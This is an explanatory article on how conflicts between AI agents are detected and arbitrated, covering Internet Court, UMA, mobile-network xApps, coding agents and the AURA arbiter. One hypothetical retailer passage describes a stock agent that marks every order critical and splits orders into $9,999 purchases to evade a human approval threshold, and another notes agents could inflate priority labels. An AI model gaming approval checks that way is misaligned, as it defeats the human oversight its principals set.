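# Automated arbitration of conflicts between AI systems: detecting conflicts, testing fairness and handling appeals

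## What conflicts between AI systems are and how they can be settled

Automated arbitration of conflicts between AI systems is the use of software to decide what happens when the actions or claims of two or more AI systems are incompatible. The software can be a fixed rule, an AI model or a group of models that vote, and people may hear complaints about its decisions. The subject matters mainly because of AI agents, which are software systems that run on an AI model and take actions, such as buying, scheduling or controlling equipment, for a person or organisation called the principal. According to Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, customers of the brokerage Robinhood already let agents trade for them on custom instructions, and SAP's Joule helps businesses find suppliers and procure goods. When agents with different principals share a market or a building,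 some of their actions will conflict.

The field is young, and vendors have written much of the literature on it. Better evidence comes from online marketplaces, which have handled disputes between human buyers and sellers for about 25 years, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and sometimes dispute what happened.

### From conflict to dispute

A conflict exists when the actions, instructions or claims of two or more AI systems are incompatible, whether or not anyone notices. For example, two heating controllers with opposite targets are in conflict even if neither has a record of the other and the only sign is a high gas bill.

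A dispute is a conflict that a party has formally submitted for decision. Many conflicts never become disputes, because one agent tries again later or a principal accepts the loss. The arbiter is whatever decides the conflict for the parties, which can be a one-line priority rule, an AI model, a panel or a retired judge. The ruling is the arbiter's decision together with the remedy.

Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) describes an early tool from the Internet Court project, a scheme for settling disputes between agents, that uses an arbiter only when the parties can't agree. Two parties first write an agreement that contains a statement, guidelines for judging it and a definition of what counts as evidence. If both later accept the same outcome, the agreement closes at once without an arbiter. If they don't, they submit evidence, and a jury of AI models answers "party A", "party B" or "undetermined".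 The "undetermined" option matters because an arbiter that must name a winner will name one even when the evidence favours nobody, and the losing principal can't tell such a ruling from a well-founded one. The tool ran on a test network, which doesn't use real money.

### Four kinds of conflict

- Competing claims on a shared resource: the agents of two delivery firms both try to reserve the same loading bay for nine o'clock.
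- Contradictory commands: one agent lowers the heating in an office to save energy while another raises it to keep the staff comfortable.
- Disagreement over performance: a sofa arrives in a shade that the buyer's agent rejects as the wrong colour and the seller's agent defends as what the order described.
- Disagreement over a fact: the sofa is torn, and the seller's agent claims that the tear happened after delivery.

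Both problems with the sofa come from an example in Forbes Hrvatska, which also includes a delivery two weeks late. A late order can lead to two kinds of disagreement, sometimes at once. The two sides disagree over performance if they accept the delivery date but read the contract differently, and over a fact if they have different dates on record.

Different kinds of conflict require an arbiter to know different things. A conflict over a loading bay or a thermostat is about what should happen next. Neither agent need have done anything wrong, and a decision is often useless if it comes too late, such as after the lorry has arrived. Disputes about performance or fact concern what has already happened, so there is usually time to gather evidence, and one party may owe the other money.

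Evidence is far more useful for settling disagreements over facts than disagreements over performance. ENTER.CO's *Crean la "Internet Court" para resolver disputas entre agentes de IA* describes an easy case in which an agent buys computing from an AI service, the activity log shows an outage, and the buyer receives compensation on terms that both sides had already accepted. If both parties trust the log, almost nothing is left to judge. In a disagreement over performance, the question may be whether a shade of blue counts as the blue that the buyer ordered, which even a complete log can't settle.

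The IETF's *ADRP* (2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, makes the same point about cryptographic records. Such a record can prove that an agent took certain actions, but not that those actions satisfied the principal's instructions, so better records leave the parties disputing what the instructions meant. According to a figure the draft cites from Kleros, a service that pays crowds of human jurors to decide online disputes, about 40% of decentralised arbitration cases are about an ambiguous specification rather than whether something happened. That figure may be unreliable, because the document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Publication there doesn't imply that the IETF has endorsed the draft or checked its figures. The argument holds without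 the figure, and it suggests that builders of such systems should work on acceptance criteria as well as logging. These criteria are tests, agreed before the work starts, that define a satisfactory delivery.

### Four ways of settling a conflict

Methods of settling conflicts differ in who decides and whether the decision is binding. In negotiation, the parties decide for themselves, and neither is bound until both accept. In mediation, a third party proposes terms, but the parties still decide and either can withdraw. With fixed precedence rules, whoever wrote the rule decided before the conflict arose, for example that emergency vehicles go first or that the earliest request wins. The rule is binding because the system carries it out. In arbitration, a third party decides after examining the particular case, and the parties are bound because they agreed in advance to accept the result.

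Each method has an obvious weakness. Negotiation breaks down when the parties most need an answer, and it favours the principal with the better agent. Mediation can fail in the same way, because a party that benefits from delay can refuse every proposal. A precedence rule is fast and predictable, but it can only use facts that its author thought of, and "earliest request wins" is no help in choosing the colour of a sofa. Arbitration can settle that kind of question, but the outcome depends on whether the arbiter is competent and even-handed, which is much harder to check for an AI model than for a one-line rule.

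In practice, designers combine the methods. The Internet Court tool starts with a step close to negotiation, in which the case closes if the parties agree, and arbitrates only what remains unresolved.

"Binding" also has two meanings. A ruling can bind in law, meaning the loser could not get a court to ignore it, or in practice, meaning it moves the money. Legal force depends partly on a valid arbitration agreement, and the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) presents a standard that would let agents find and verify such terms. Practical force can come from escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules, so the ruling can be carried out without the loser's consent. A scheme can therefore be fully effective with no legal standing, which is convenient for small sums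 but worrying when a ruling is mistaken.

### Where the methods come from

Research on multi-agent systems, which studies how autonomous programs interact, dealt with conflicts between programs long before they could hold a conversation. In 1980 Reid Smith published the contract net protocol, in which one program announces a task, others bid for it and the announcer awards the job. *Rules of Encounter* (1994), by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, used game theory to design negotiation rules under which a self-interested agent does best by behaving simply and honestly. In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz instead proposed "social laws", restrictions on every agent's behaviour that designers fix in advance to prevent collisions, much as a rule to keep right saves drivers from negotiating at each bend. Later work on norms added sanctions for agents that break the rules. Today's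 precedence rules and bidding schemes descend from this research, but its guarantees are harder to apply to today's systems. They usually assume that each agent has well-defined goals and a known set of actions, and neither is true of an agent negotiating in ordinary English over whether a report is "thorough".

Online dispute resolution developed separately, for disputes between people. In the late 1990s eBay tried email mediation between buyers and sellers who had never met. It later moved most of the work to software that asked the buyer to pick a problem from a list and offered the seller a set of standard remedies. Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, has said that they handled about 60 million disputes a year, most of them without staff involvement, though his figure is unaudited. The ADRP draft says that platforms such as eBay, Upwork and Stripe Connect can resolve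 60 to 95% of disputes automatically, also without independent confirmation. The European Union's platform for consumer disputes closed in July 2025 after years in which only about 200 cases a year reached a dispute body, because traders could ignore the complaints it forwarded. eBay and PayPal, by contrast, could reverse a payment. Control of the money seems to have mattered more than the quality of the procedure, and the designers of agent schemes appear to have learned from this, since nearly all of them start from escrow.

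Another forerunner of automated arbitration is UMA, a blockchain protocol that settles bets on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Later experiments on AI arbiters use its cases. After the event, someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, which they lose if the proposal turns out to be wrong. If nobody objects during a waiting period, typically two hours on Polymarket, the proposal stands and the market pays out. The great majority of questions are settled this way, without a judge. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the proposal by posting a matching bond. On Polymarket, a first challenge restarts the question with a new proposal, and a second sends it to a vote of the people who hold UMA's tokens. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter has staked. The losing side forfeits its bond, part of which goes to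 the winner. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward and the others lose a little, so every voter has a reason to guess what the others will choose. The majority usually chooses the true outcome, but not always, and a large token holder can sway the result. The disputes are mostly between human bettors, over facts or the wording of a question, so they are good test material for disagreements of that kind but of little use for studying conflicts over loading bays.

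### Where things stand in late 2026

The most visible scheme is Internet Court, an open standard that a consortium of 27 companies launched on 10 July 2026. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a client link, reports that the GenLayer Foundation leads the consortium and that other members include the crypto exchange OKX and the blockchain developer Matter Labs. The standard combines existing protocols. ERC-8004 identifies the agents, Google's A2A carries their negotiation, Coinbase's x402 handles the payment, and a contested deal goes to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA. GenLayer has a set of AI models vote on the case. Only this route fits the consortium's claim that no human need take part, since Kleros relies on human jurors and UMA on its token holders.

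Albert Castellana, whose company GenLayer Labs built the technology, told Forbes Hrvatska that the aim is not to compete with the justice system. He has in mind something like a $10,000 dispute that is too small to justify a lawyer but that the system might resolve within minutes for a few cents. The Sociable compares this speed with an average of 344 days for an American civil case. That comparison favors the AI jury, which has to improve on the service that marketplaces and card companies already offer. A buyer who receives the wrong sofa today complains to one of them rather than to a judge.

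Actual use of GenLayer appears modest. Forbes Hrvatska gives the example of Collective Memory, a social platform that rewards people for photographs and reports and uses GenLayer when someone contests an image. These disputes are about people's content, not between two agents. GenLayer's main network was expected in the fourth quarter of 2026, but by early November there was no public sign that it had opened. The project's roadmap had put two more test networks, Bradbury and then Clarke, before it, and GenLayer planned to start the final security audits only once Clarke was running.

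Circle, the company behind the dollar-backed digital currency USDC, plans to keep people involved in settling disputes over AI agents' work. In an October interview, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that when someone contests work an agent did for a person or another agent, AI jurors or arbitrators would review it alongside human arbitrators before a decision on payment. He did not present this as a live service, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026), and the article leaves open who prevails when the humans and the models disagree. Arc, the blockchain that would host the service, is already running and handled about 500,000 transactions a day at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) lists identity checks, user mandates and activity records among Circle's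 plans for agents on Arc, all still in progress. It does not mention arbitration, though the records would be useful to an arbiter.

Standards work is at a similar stage. The IETF's *ADP* (2025), an earlier draft than ADRP, aimed to make existing frameworks, such as the United Nations' model law on conciliation, usable for disputes between agents. That version expired in April 2026, as all Internet-Drafts do after six months. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts the Agentic Arbitration Protocol Community Group, which is drafting machine-readable formats that agents could use to file and defend cases without human help. W3C's hosting does not imply that it endorses the group's work.

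There appears to be no public count of real disputes between agents, or of how often an arbiter decided them correctly. The launch announcements offer market forecasts instead. The Sociable repeats McKinsey's estimate that agents could mediate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer commerce by 2030, and the American Arbitration Association cites Gartner's forecast of $15 trillion in business purchases by 2028. Here the forecasts are promotional. They describe a market the sponsors hope to serve and don't estimate how many transactions would go wrong. The other commonly cited statistic, Adobe's 4,700% rise in traffic from AI tools to American retail sites in the year to July 2025, measures visits, not purchases. In early November, EconoTimes reported that Expedia's chief executive had not yet seen AI agents change how people book travel.

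## Detecting a conflict

A conflict can last for weeks before either principal learns of it. Software can look for one before the agents act by comparing their instructions and plans, while they act by monitoring whatever they share, and afterwards by comparing logs, messages and complaints. Earlier detection can prevent more damage but relies on less evidence. The conflicts a detector can find at each stage depend on how the two systems affect each other, and engineers of mobile networks have worked out this relationship in detail.

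### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Open RAN is a way of building mobile networks that lets an operator combine software from rival vendors. Small control applications called xApps run side by side on one controller. Each changes settings such as transmission power to improve certain performance measures, such as the dropped-call rate. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, classifies conflicts between xApps as direct, indirect or implicit. In *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) found the official definitions unclear and gave an example of each type.

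In a direct conflict, two applications try to set the same parameter to different values. For example, an xApp that manages coverage and an xApp that manages handovers between cells both control transmission power, and they try to set it to different levels.

In an indirect conflict, the applications change different parameters, but one change harms a measure that the other application is responsible for. For example, the coverage xApp tilts an antenna, and the handover xApp's rate of dropped calls goes up.

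In an implicit conflict, no recorded link connects the changed parameter to the performance measure that gets worse. For example, a load-balancing xApp moves some users from a crowded cell to neighbouring cells while an energy-saving xApp lowers the power of those neighbours. The moved users get a weak signal and many of their handovers fail, although both applications worked as intended.

To find a direct conflict, a program only has to compare two commands. Indirect conflicts take more work to find because, according to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), the operator has to observe how the applications' actions together affect a measure. Implicit conflicts are the hardest to find. *Misconfiguration in O-RAN* (2024) points out that the operator doesn't know in advance which applications are responsible and has only a bad reading with many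 possible causes. Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit therefore depends partly on what the operator knows. Once an engineer has traced the failed handovers to the power setting and recorded the link, the next conflict of that kind is indirect.

Conflicts also occur in home automation. *SHACR* (2026) describes three rules at the entrance of a flat that share a motion sensor. None of the rules is faulty by itself, but together they leave the flat unsecured.

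Wadud and his co-authors trained AI models to classify conflicts and reported near-perfect accuracy at 3.2 times the speed of fixed rules. Their training data came from a simulator, because real networks rarely show every kind of conflict and most xApps are not open source. A simulator can only produce the links its designers wrote into it, so the result is weak evidence that such models can find hidden links.

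### Recurring causes

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, a study of AI agents that run parts of a power grid, list five causes that recur across fields:

- goals that pull against each other
- competition for a shared resource
- information that is partial or differs between the agents
- authority split among several bodies
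- poor timing or synchronisation

Their example involves at least two of these. One application is meant to use a battery so that its owner consumes more of the electricity produced on site, while the grid operator's application is meant to use the same battery to steady the grid's frequency. The list comes from earlier literature and doesn't count how often each cause occurs, so it can't show which is most common. A builder can still use it as a checklist, because the causes appear in different records. For example, a register of devices shows a shared battery, but a timing problem appears only in a log with accurate clocks.

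### Before the agents act

Researchers studying multi-agent systems have long looked for contradictions between norms, which are the obligations, permissions and prohibitions that apply to an agent. For example, one norm may require an agent to delete a customer's records while another forbids it. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) explains that two obligations can also conflict if the agent can't fulfil both at once. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a semi-automatic tool by Aires and colleagues that extracts norms from the text of an ordinary contract, compares them and sorts the potential conflicts by type, such as a permission against a prohibition.

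This kind of check works well for a short list of rules with clear conditions, but it can't show in advance that a large system has no conflicts. The rules that apply at a given moment depend on what the agents have done and in what order, and the number of possible histories soon exceeds what a program can examine.

Language models can detect contradictions in instructions that nobody has turned into formal rules, but they may not report what they find. *ConInstruct* (2025) gave models instructions that contained planted contradictions. Qwen2.5-32B could identify conflicts with nearly 100% accuracy when an instruction contained more than two, yet models like it usually answered without mentioning the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged a conflict in 32% of its answers when there were one or two, and in 64% when there were five or six. Newer models have overtaken both, so these rates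 are out of date. Making the conflict check a separate step with its own required output is still an easy way to keep a model from skipping it.

Telephone engineers call a related problem feature interaction, in which one feature changes or defeats another. Call waiting and voicemail, for example, both respond to a call that arrives while the line is busy. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues) sorts the research into software engineering, formal methods and online techniques, which work while the system runs. The online techniques matter most when agents have different principals. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) assumes a market in which competing firms build the features and can't or won't exchange information about them, and it bases its solution on an online technique. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent are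 in that position, since neither principal wants to reveal its limits to the other.

An operator that controls the platform can run the applications in a sandbox first. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a tool that profiles each xApp under controlled conditions and estimates how severe a conflict would be. This suits software with fixed behaviour, but an agent that learns, or whose model the vendor updates every month, may act differently from its profile.

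Most of the recent experiments with language-model agents concern programming, where several agents can change the same program and software can check whether the results fit together. An obvious test before combining two changes is to check whether they edit the same file. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) measured how many conflicts this test misses. Of the 715 pairs of changes in its sample, 167 conflicted when merged with Git, the standard version-control program. In 79 of those 167 pairs (47.3%), the agents had edited no file in common, so checking for shared files could find at most 52.7% of the conflicts.

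A list of edited files can miss a conflict because it covers only what each agent itself wrote, while Git compares everything that has changed on either branch since the two split, including older work that an agent inherited. A simple rule that looked for overlap in that fuller history found 94.9% of the conflicts in the test portion of the sample. Given only the lists of edited files, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, found 92% of the conflicts in which both agents had edited the same file, but only 2 of the 79 in which they had not.

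### While the agents act

Once agents are running, a monitor can watch what they share. Wadud et al. describe a typical sequence for a mobile network. A monitoring component compares every performance measure with its target. When a measure misses its target, a second component looks up which parameters have changed recently and which applications changed them. It then uses tables that link parameters, measures and applications to decide whether the breach came from a direct, indirect or implicit conflict.

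The number of combinations to check grows quickly. The same paper estimates that 20 applications that each adjust five shared parameters create about 10,000 combinations in every control interval. Starting from a breached target narrows the search, but it means waiting until some harm has occurred.

Detecting a conflict also depends on choosing the right measures to monitor. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, and the cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000. To avoid this, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its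 bulk discounts and its profit, while both agents meet their targets. A monitor that tracked only those targets would miss the conflict. It would need a measure that is neither agent's target, such as the total cost per item sold.

That escalation is a slow case of oscillation, where two systems keep undoing each other's changes. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) produced a fast case on a test network with a simulated radio link. One agent reserved more capacity for a group of users to protect them from delay. The other cut total capacity to save energy whenever some appeared unused. The cut brought the delay back, the first agent reserved more, and the cycle began again.

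Delayed information makes this worse. Each agent acted every five seconds, but an action took about seven seconds to affect the readings, so an agent could repeat a correction before seeing the effect of the previous one, and overshoot. According to the paper's model, the swing should be at least the step size multiplied by the number of decision periods in the delay, rounded up. With steps of two units of capacity, the minimum swing is four units. When heavy traffic returned in the second half of each run, total capacity moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 units in the five runs. These figures support the general account better than they support the formula, whose conditions may not have held throughout.

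The comparison with a single agent is more convincing. Total capacity never changed when only the protective agent was running, but it swung by 8.4 units on average when both were, even after an initial settling period. A fixed-rule arbiter nearly removed the swings. Both agents followed simple rules, so this oscillation can occur without a sophisticated model. A monitor can look for the pattern by counting how often a shared setting reverses direction over a period much longer than the delay, and recording which agents caused the reversals. If it is safe, pausing one agent for a few minutes will show whether the swings depend on both.

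AI systems can conflict over claims as well as commands. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim when an agent writes it to a shared memory. Symbolic checks, which take little computation, run first, and a language model examines only the cases they leave unresolved. The system keeps contested claims labelled as such. It reached 97% accuracy on a test of conflicting claims, against 61% for the best method that only combined the agents' answers. Removing either the symbolic checks or the language model lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points.

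A warning during the action may still be too late. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) had one agent change an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that used the old field. The two pieces of code merged without errors, but the invoice totals were wrong. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs failed when the second agent got no warning, and all 15 failed when it got one during the work. All 15 succeeded when a planner told it about the new field before it started. However, the warning was deliberately vague while the plan spelled out the change, so the two differed in detail as well as timing. Muku's scripted simulations separate these factors somewhat better. In the simulations, warnings worked as well as planning when one job followed another, but helped little or not at all when the jobs ran at the same time. The models used in the live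 runs are no longer the newest, and Muku built the planner being tested.

### After the agents have acted

Logs and messages offer the most evidence if the contradictory items end up in the same place. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) planted 73 contradictions between figures in collections of business documents, such as two different revenues for the same company and year. It asked agents for a report on problems in the documents without telling them about the contradictions. The agents ran on recent small models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

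A single agent reported 16.2% of the contradictions. When a lead agent had to divide the reading among several workers, the workers together read both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for the single agent, but detection fell to 13.2%. The workers passed on both figures for only about a third of the pairs they had read, because a figure that looks unremarkable in one document is easily left out of a summary. Detection was highest, at 24.2%, when the lead could choose whether to delegate and could read the documents itself.

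These agents all worked for the same principal and had no reason to hide anything. When agents work for rival principals, one may also omit a figure from its summary on purpose. After a failed transaction, a program should therefore compare both sides' original entries, matched by order number and time, rather than each agent's account of what happened.

Detecting a conflict also requires a fair baseline. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) studied pairs of code changes that work separately and break when combined. They ran the same tests on each change alone and then on both together, and counted only the failures that the combination introduced. In the first version of their procedure, they had run only each change's own tests on it alone but both sets of tests on the combination, which made existing faults look like conflicts. After they corrected this and discarded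 the agents' edits to the tests, only one of 834 runs on real pairs of changes to Django, a web framework, showed a conflict.

On tasks that the same researchers designed to cause conflicts, 97% of runs produced a conflict. The real changes had already passed human review, which may have removed the conflicts, so neither number measures how often conflicts occur in everyday work. The gap between the two is a reason for caution about any detector whose reported success comes from a test set full of planted conflicts.

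A difference between the effects an agent declared and those observed could also be evidence of a conflict. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest checking each agent for such differences and isolating those whose behaviour diverges, though they haven't tested the idea.

Complaints are the last resort for detecting conflicts. They require no work from the operator until one arrives, but they reveal only the conflicts that someone noticed and thought worth pursuing. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that people dispute about 1.5% of the outcomes proposed to UMA, which settles Polymarket's bets. The share of wrong outcomes could be higher or lower, since people leave some errors unchallenged and dispute some correct outcomes.

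Finding a conflict late also limits how well it can be resolved. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), coding agents worked in parallel on contradictory tasks, and a model then tried to reconcile their work. For open-weight models unaware of each other's work, reconciliation raised the success rate from 9% to 19%. The best parallel arrangement with reconciliation reached 28%, while having each agent hand its work to the next reached 60%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the method of combining the work made no significant difference.

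### Predicting disputes from the rules

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether models could predict a dispute from the text of an agreement, before anyone had acted on it. Four models were shown twelve worked examples, then given the rule text and dates of 549 Polymarket events that users later disputed and 549 that nobody disputed. Since the two groups were equal in size, guessing would be right half the time.

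The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 57.0% of cases. Of the events it flagged, 63.1% were disputed (its precision), and it flagged 33.9% of all disputed events (its recall). GPT-4o was right in only 40.0% of cases, so reversing its answers would have given 60.0% accuracy, higher than the best model's. The features GPT-4o treated as signs of a dispute were more common in the rules of undisputed events.

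Newer models have overtaken all four, but better reading may not help them much in predicting disputes. Wen and his co-authors conclude that disputes arise mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. One of their cases asked whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. The word "suit" seemed clear until he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket that some bettors called a suit and others didn't. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly or show whether a model that also followed the news could give a useful warning. Models did much better at deciding disputes that people had already raised.

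Even the precision of 63.1% is higher than the detector would achieve in ordinary use, because half of the test events were disputed and disputes are normally rare. A recall of 33.9% means that the model correctly flagged 186 of the 549 disputed events. For 63.1% of all flags to be correct, it must also have flagged about 109 of the 549 undisputed events, which is a false-alarm rate of 19.9%.

Now take 1,000 ordinary cases and UMA's dispute rate of 1.5%, as Kota reports it:

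| | Disputed | Undisputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 196 | 201 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 789 | 799 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

Only 5 of the detector's 201 flags, about 2.5%, are correct. Picking 201 cases at random would catch about 3 disputes, so the detector is a little better than chance. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 19.9% to about 0.5%.

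The true rate may be lower than 1.5%. Wen et al. retrieved 140,582 events from Polymarket and found that 558 of them, or 0.4%, were disputed, although the total includes markets that were still open. At 0.4%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

### What misses and false alarms cost

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system flags a conflict. A lower threshold finds more conflicts but raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed conflict can mean that two lorries arrive at one loading bay or that an invoice is wrong by a factor of a hundred. A false alarm can delay a harmless job or take up a person's time, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop reading the alarms.

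As a rough rule, a check is worth making when the chance of a conflict, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. For the 1,000 cases above, this makes the dispute predictor useful only when a dispute costs between 40 and about 80 times as much as a check. A flagged case has a 2.5% chance of a dispute, so below 40 times even flagged cases are not worth checking. An unflagged case still has a chance of about 1.2%, so above about 80 times the operator should check every case and does not need the predictor.

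How a system responds to a flag matters as much as the threshold for raising one. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested this with coding agents running on DeepSeek V4 models. Each agent declared its planned edits, and a fixed program decided whether two agents could work at the same time. The study ran 30 pairs of jobs, half of them conflicting, three times each under every policy.

| Policy | Conflicting runs made to wait | Harmless runs made to wait | Runs in which both jobs succeeded |
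|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Strict check | 100% | 93.3% | 50.0% |
| Selective check | 66.7% | 13.3% | 22.2% |
| Always one after the other | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

The strict check caught every conflict, but it delayed nearly everything else and had the same success rate as never working in parallel. The selective check was much better at telling conflicting jobs from harmless ones, but its success rate was slightly lower than with no check at all, because a separate safeguard stopped any agent that edited outside its declared area. That safeguard ended 46 of the 90 runs, and in 45 of those the agent was editing a file it had declared, but in a different part. False alarms under the strict check only made agents wait, and harmless pairs succeeded as often as before (40%), whereas false alarms under the selective check ended jobs, and the success rate of harmless pairs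 fell to 11.1%. A system likely to raise many false alarms should therefore respond mildly, such as with a short delay or a request for a revised plan, and block only actions that nobody can reverse.

Sometimes no threshold is needed. Subramanian and his co-authors built a model to rank pairs of code changes by risk. Checking the riskiest third would have found 81.2% of the conflicts, and checking the riskiest half would have found 96.6%, so the last few conflicts take the most checks to find. They then measured the exact check, a trial merge, and found that it usually took 0.02 seconds. They advise checking every pair when the exact test is that fast. Ranking makes sense when the test is slow or expensive, for instance when it means running a whole program or paying a person to read a contract.

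An operator who inspects only flagged cases never sees the conflicts that the detector misses. Inspecting a random sample of unflagged cases as well can reveal some of them. At the rates in the Polymarket example, a sample of 500 would contain about six disputes, enough to show that the detector misses some but too few to estimate precisely how many.

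## Settling clashes over shared resources by fixed rules

When agents act directly on a shared resource, the latest command stays in effect until another one arrives. An operator can change this by placing an arbiter between the agents and the resource. Each agent then submits a proposal, and only accepted proposals take effect. This works only if every command passes through the arbiter. For example, an agent that can also control a shared thermostat through the manufacturer's app can ignore the rules that bind the other agents.

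### Three checks on a mobile network

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang built such an arbiter, called AURA, for the two agents that kept undoing each other's changes on their test network. A proposal names the shared setting to change, the size of the change and a priority class. AURA needs no information about how the agent reached its decision. It applies three checks:

1. **Feasibility.** After the change, the capacity reserved for the two groups of users must not exceed the total cap, the cap must not exceed the cell's 51 units, and the protected group must keep a minimum share.
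2. **Waiting time.** Eight seconds must have passed since the last change to the same setting.
3. **Minimum size.** The change must be at least one unit.

If two proposals conflict, restoring the protected group's delay target comes first, then raising the other group's throughput, then saving energy. A rejected proposal goes back to the agent with the condition it failed, so the agent can take a new reading and try again.

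The delay in the readings causes the oscillation. The eight-second waiting time is slightly longer than that delay, so every accepted change to a setting is based on readings that already reflect the previous change.

AURA's feasibility check rejects any proposal that would leave more units reserved than the cap allows. In the experiment, each run began with 22 units reserved for the protected group, 18 for the other group and a cap of 48, which left 8 units spare. One agent raised the protected share and the other lowered the cap, both in steps of two. Roughly where the runs settled, the protected group had 26 units, the other group still had 18 and the cap was 44, so no units were spare. Cutting the cap to 42 would put it below the 44 units already reserved, and raising the protected share to 28 would reserve 46 units out of 44. AURA rejects both proposals, however often the agents repeat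 them.

Over five runs, AURA rejected 548 proposals, 537 of them on feasibility and 11 on waiting time. The minimum size never caused a rejection, because the agents' steps were always twice the minimum. After the initial settling period, the protected group's share swung by 10.4 units without the arbiter and 1.4 with it, while the cap swung by 8.4 without it and 0.4 with it. The experiment didn't switch off the checks one at a time, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the waiting time, which caused only 2% of the rejections.

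The paper also offers a stability guarantee. If the waiting time is longer than the delay in the readings, and the minimum size is no larger than the agents' steps, AURA will accept only a finite number of changes. The network then settles at, or within the minimum step of, a setting that respects all the limits, and the protected group never falls below its minimum share on the way. The proof is only a sketch, and one step looks doubtful because it assumes that any change that harms a higher-priority goal would break a feasibility limit. The limits apply to shares of capacity, but the highest-priority goal is a short delay, which also depends on traffic.

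The guarantee doesn't mean that every agent will do better, and one agent did not improve. The table shows how often each group of users missed its target.

| Arrangement | Protected group missed its delay target | Other group missed its throughput target |
|---|---|---|
| No agents, settings fixed | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 92.9% | 0.3% |

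The simulated radio link was so noisy that the protected group missed its target most of the time under every arrangement, so the absolute miss rate means little. AURA still had the highest miss rate. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang removed the agents and fixed the settings at 26, 18 and 44, the miss rate was 87.0%, so the settings alone don't explain AURA's worse result.

Running no agents was about as good as AURA for one group and better for the other. Under arbitration, the two agents lowered the cap by about four units, which represents some saved energy. The experiment is good evidence that an arbiter can stop two agents from harming a third party, but it doesn't show that the agents were worth running.

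AURA also relies on what each agent declares about its own proposals. That was safe here because one team wrote both agents. A rival vendor could label every request urgent, much as the stock agent did in the hypothetical retailer, so the operator should assign the priority classes.

### Trading one setting for another

Raising the protected share and the cap together would resolve the stalemate at 44 units, but AURA allows each proposal to change only one setting. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest combined proposals as the next step. These would also let agents trade, with each giving way on the setting that matters less to it.

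Poudel and colleagues compared three ways of finding such trades on a simulated power grid. They chose an hour when electricity was expensive, so the cost agent requested 0.6 megawatts (MW) from diesel generators and about 0.34 MW from batteries. The reserve agent, whose objective was to save fuel and charge the batteries, requested no diesel and 0.34 MW of charging. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer a current model, and neither revealed its objective to the other.

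In negotiation, the agents exchanged offers directly. In mediation, a third language model collected their requests and proposed compromises. In procedural deconfliction, a fixed formula replaced the mediator. It starts from the midpoint of the two requests, asks for new ones and takes a weighted average, where each agent's weight is

weight = (distance from first request to last compromise) ÷ (distance from current request to last compromise)

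An agent that has moved halfway towards the first compromise gets a weight of 2 in the next average, while one that hasn't moved keeps a weight of 1.

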